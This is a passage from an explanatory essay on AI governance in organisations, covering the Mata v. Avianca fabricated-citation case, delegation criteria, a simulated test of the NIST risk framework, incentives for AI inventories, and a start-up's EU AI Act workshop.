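A rule can also apply to the result, whatever tool produced it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Bello and Hastings discuss, a US court penalised a lawyer who had filed a brief citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. The court did not need to know whether the firm had approved or listed ChatGPT. Security software would not have caught the error, since nothing confidential left the firm.

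An organisation needs rules about what information staff may enter into outside AI tools, as well as rules about the documents it sends out. In the Heppner case in 2026, a defendant typed his case strategy into a consumer AI assistant, and a court ruled that legal privilege did not protect the material. Checking the finished document would not have prevented this, because the harm came from what he typed.

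In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding how much to leave to AI: whether a qualified person can see that the output is wrong, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what follows from a bad decision. A recruiter's use of a marketing assistant to rank applicants does badly on all three, however the assistant is listed in the inventory. Wu and colleagues propose that organisations keep a record of each workflow, including what the AI may do, where people review it and how long the checking takes. They also propose surveying employees, because official figures can miss unofficial use. They have not tested the record in a workplace, and writing one for every workflow would take far longer than listing tools, so it makes sense to start with decisions about people, money and safety.

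A rule about decisions also needs someone with the power to enforce it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, with simulated employees of a lender. They say an organisation has to govern the "system-in-use", which is the tool together with the workflow, the people who rely on it, and those who supervise them.

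Simons and Broniatowski had a language model play four roles and apply the framework to problems with either a credit-scoring model or an AI assistant for loan assessors. A language model then scored the 120 answers. One criterion was governance value, meaning whether the proposed action would help the organisation see and correct problems.

| Role played | Answers with governance value (of 30) |
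|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 |
| Executive in charge of a business line | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 |
| Owner of the AI system | 3 |

Only 22 of the 120 answers plausibly reduced risk, 17 of 60 for the credit-scoring model and 5 of 60 for the assistant. Someone can adjust a scoring model's thresholds, but much of the assistant's risk comes from how loan staff rely on its drafts.

The simulation's results don't come from real organisations, and its scoring favoured executives, because an answer got full marks only if it reached someone with the authority to act. It therefore can't show how often frameworks fail, but it illustrates a difficulty that doesn't depend on the numbers. The people who see how staff use a tool usually can't change the process, and the people who can change it rarely see the use. A named decision-maker helps only if someone in the workflow can reach that person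 and get an answer.

### In defence of the list

Regulators have good reason to keep inventories even when they are incomplete. A list creates a legal duty and names a responsible person, so a company has to answer for omissions. It also gives auditors something to compare with other evidence. The Dutch auditors could measure how few systems were public because they had a register to check, whereas New York City has no central list of hiring tools and has relied mainly on complaints.

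Companies have a financial reason to list a high-risk AI system only if leaving it out carries a real risk of a penalty. Suppose assessing a system costs €20,000 and the fine for not listing it is €100,000. If a company has a 5% chance of being caught, leaving the system out costs it €5,000 on average, a quarter of the cost of the assessment. Listing is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. Sampling actual work and comparing lists with scans would raise that chance, and a lower penalty for late but voluntary entries would give companies a reason to correct their lists.

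The people who fill in the list also need a reason to care about it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who worked there as its AI governance officer, had been interpreting the EU AI Act for colleagues more or less alone. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes going through 14 of its requirements, noting what they already did, proposing actions, and ranking the actions by impact and effort.

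The developers welcomed requirements that helped them or their users. For example, they had wanted better logs for tracing customers' complaints, and the Act also requires logs, so one piece of software met both needs. They found that they already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with AI. But they saw little benefit in formal technical documentation and risk management, which they thought mainly served auditors. An inventory that serves only the regulator is likely to be seen the same way.

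Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the proposals into ordinary tasks in the company's project software and followed the work for eight weeks. One participant came to see governance "less like a necessary evil". But the start-up was unusually willing, had no high-risk products and already held two management certifications, and staff may have been polite because the researcher was also a colleague. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos judged that existing designs largely satisfied the rules on human oversight, but they did not check how customers reviewed the AI's output. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources.
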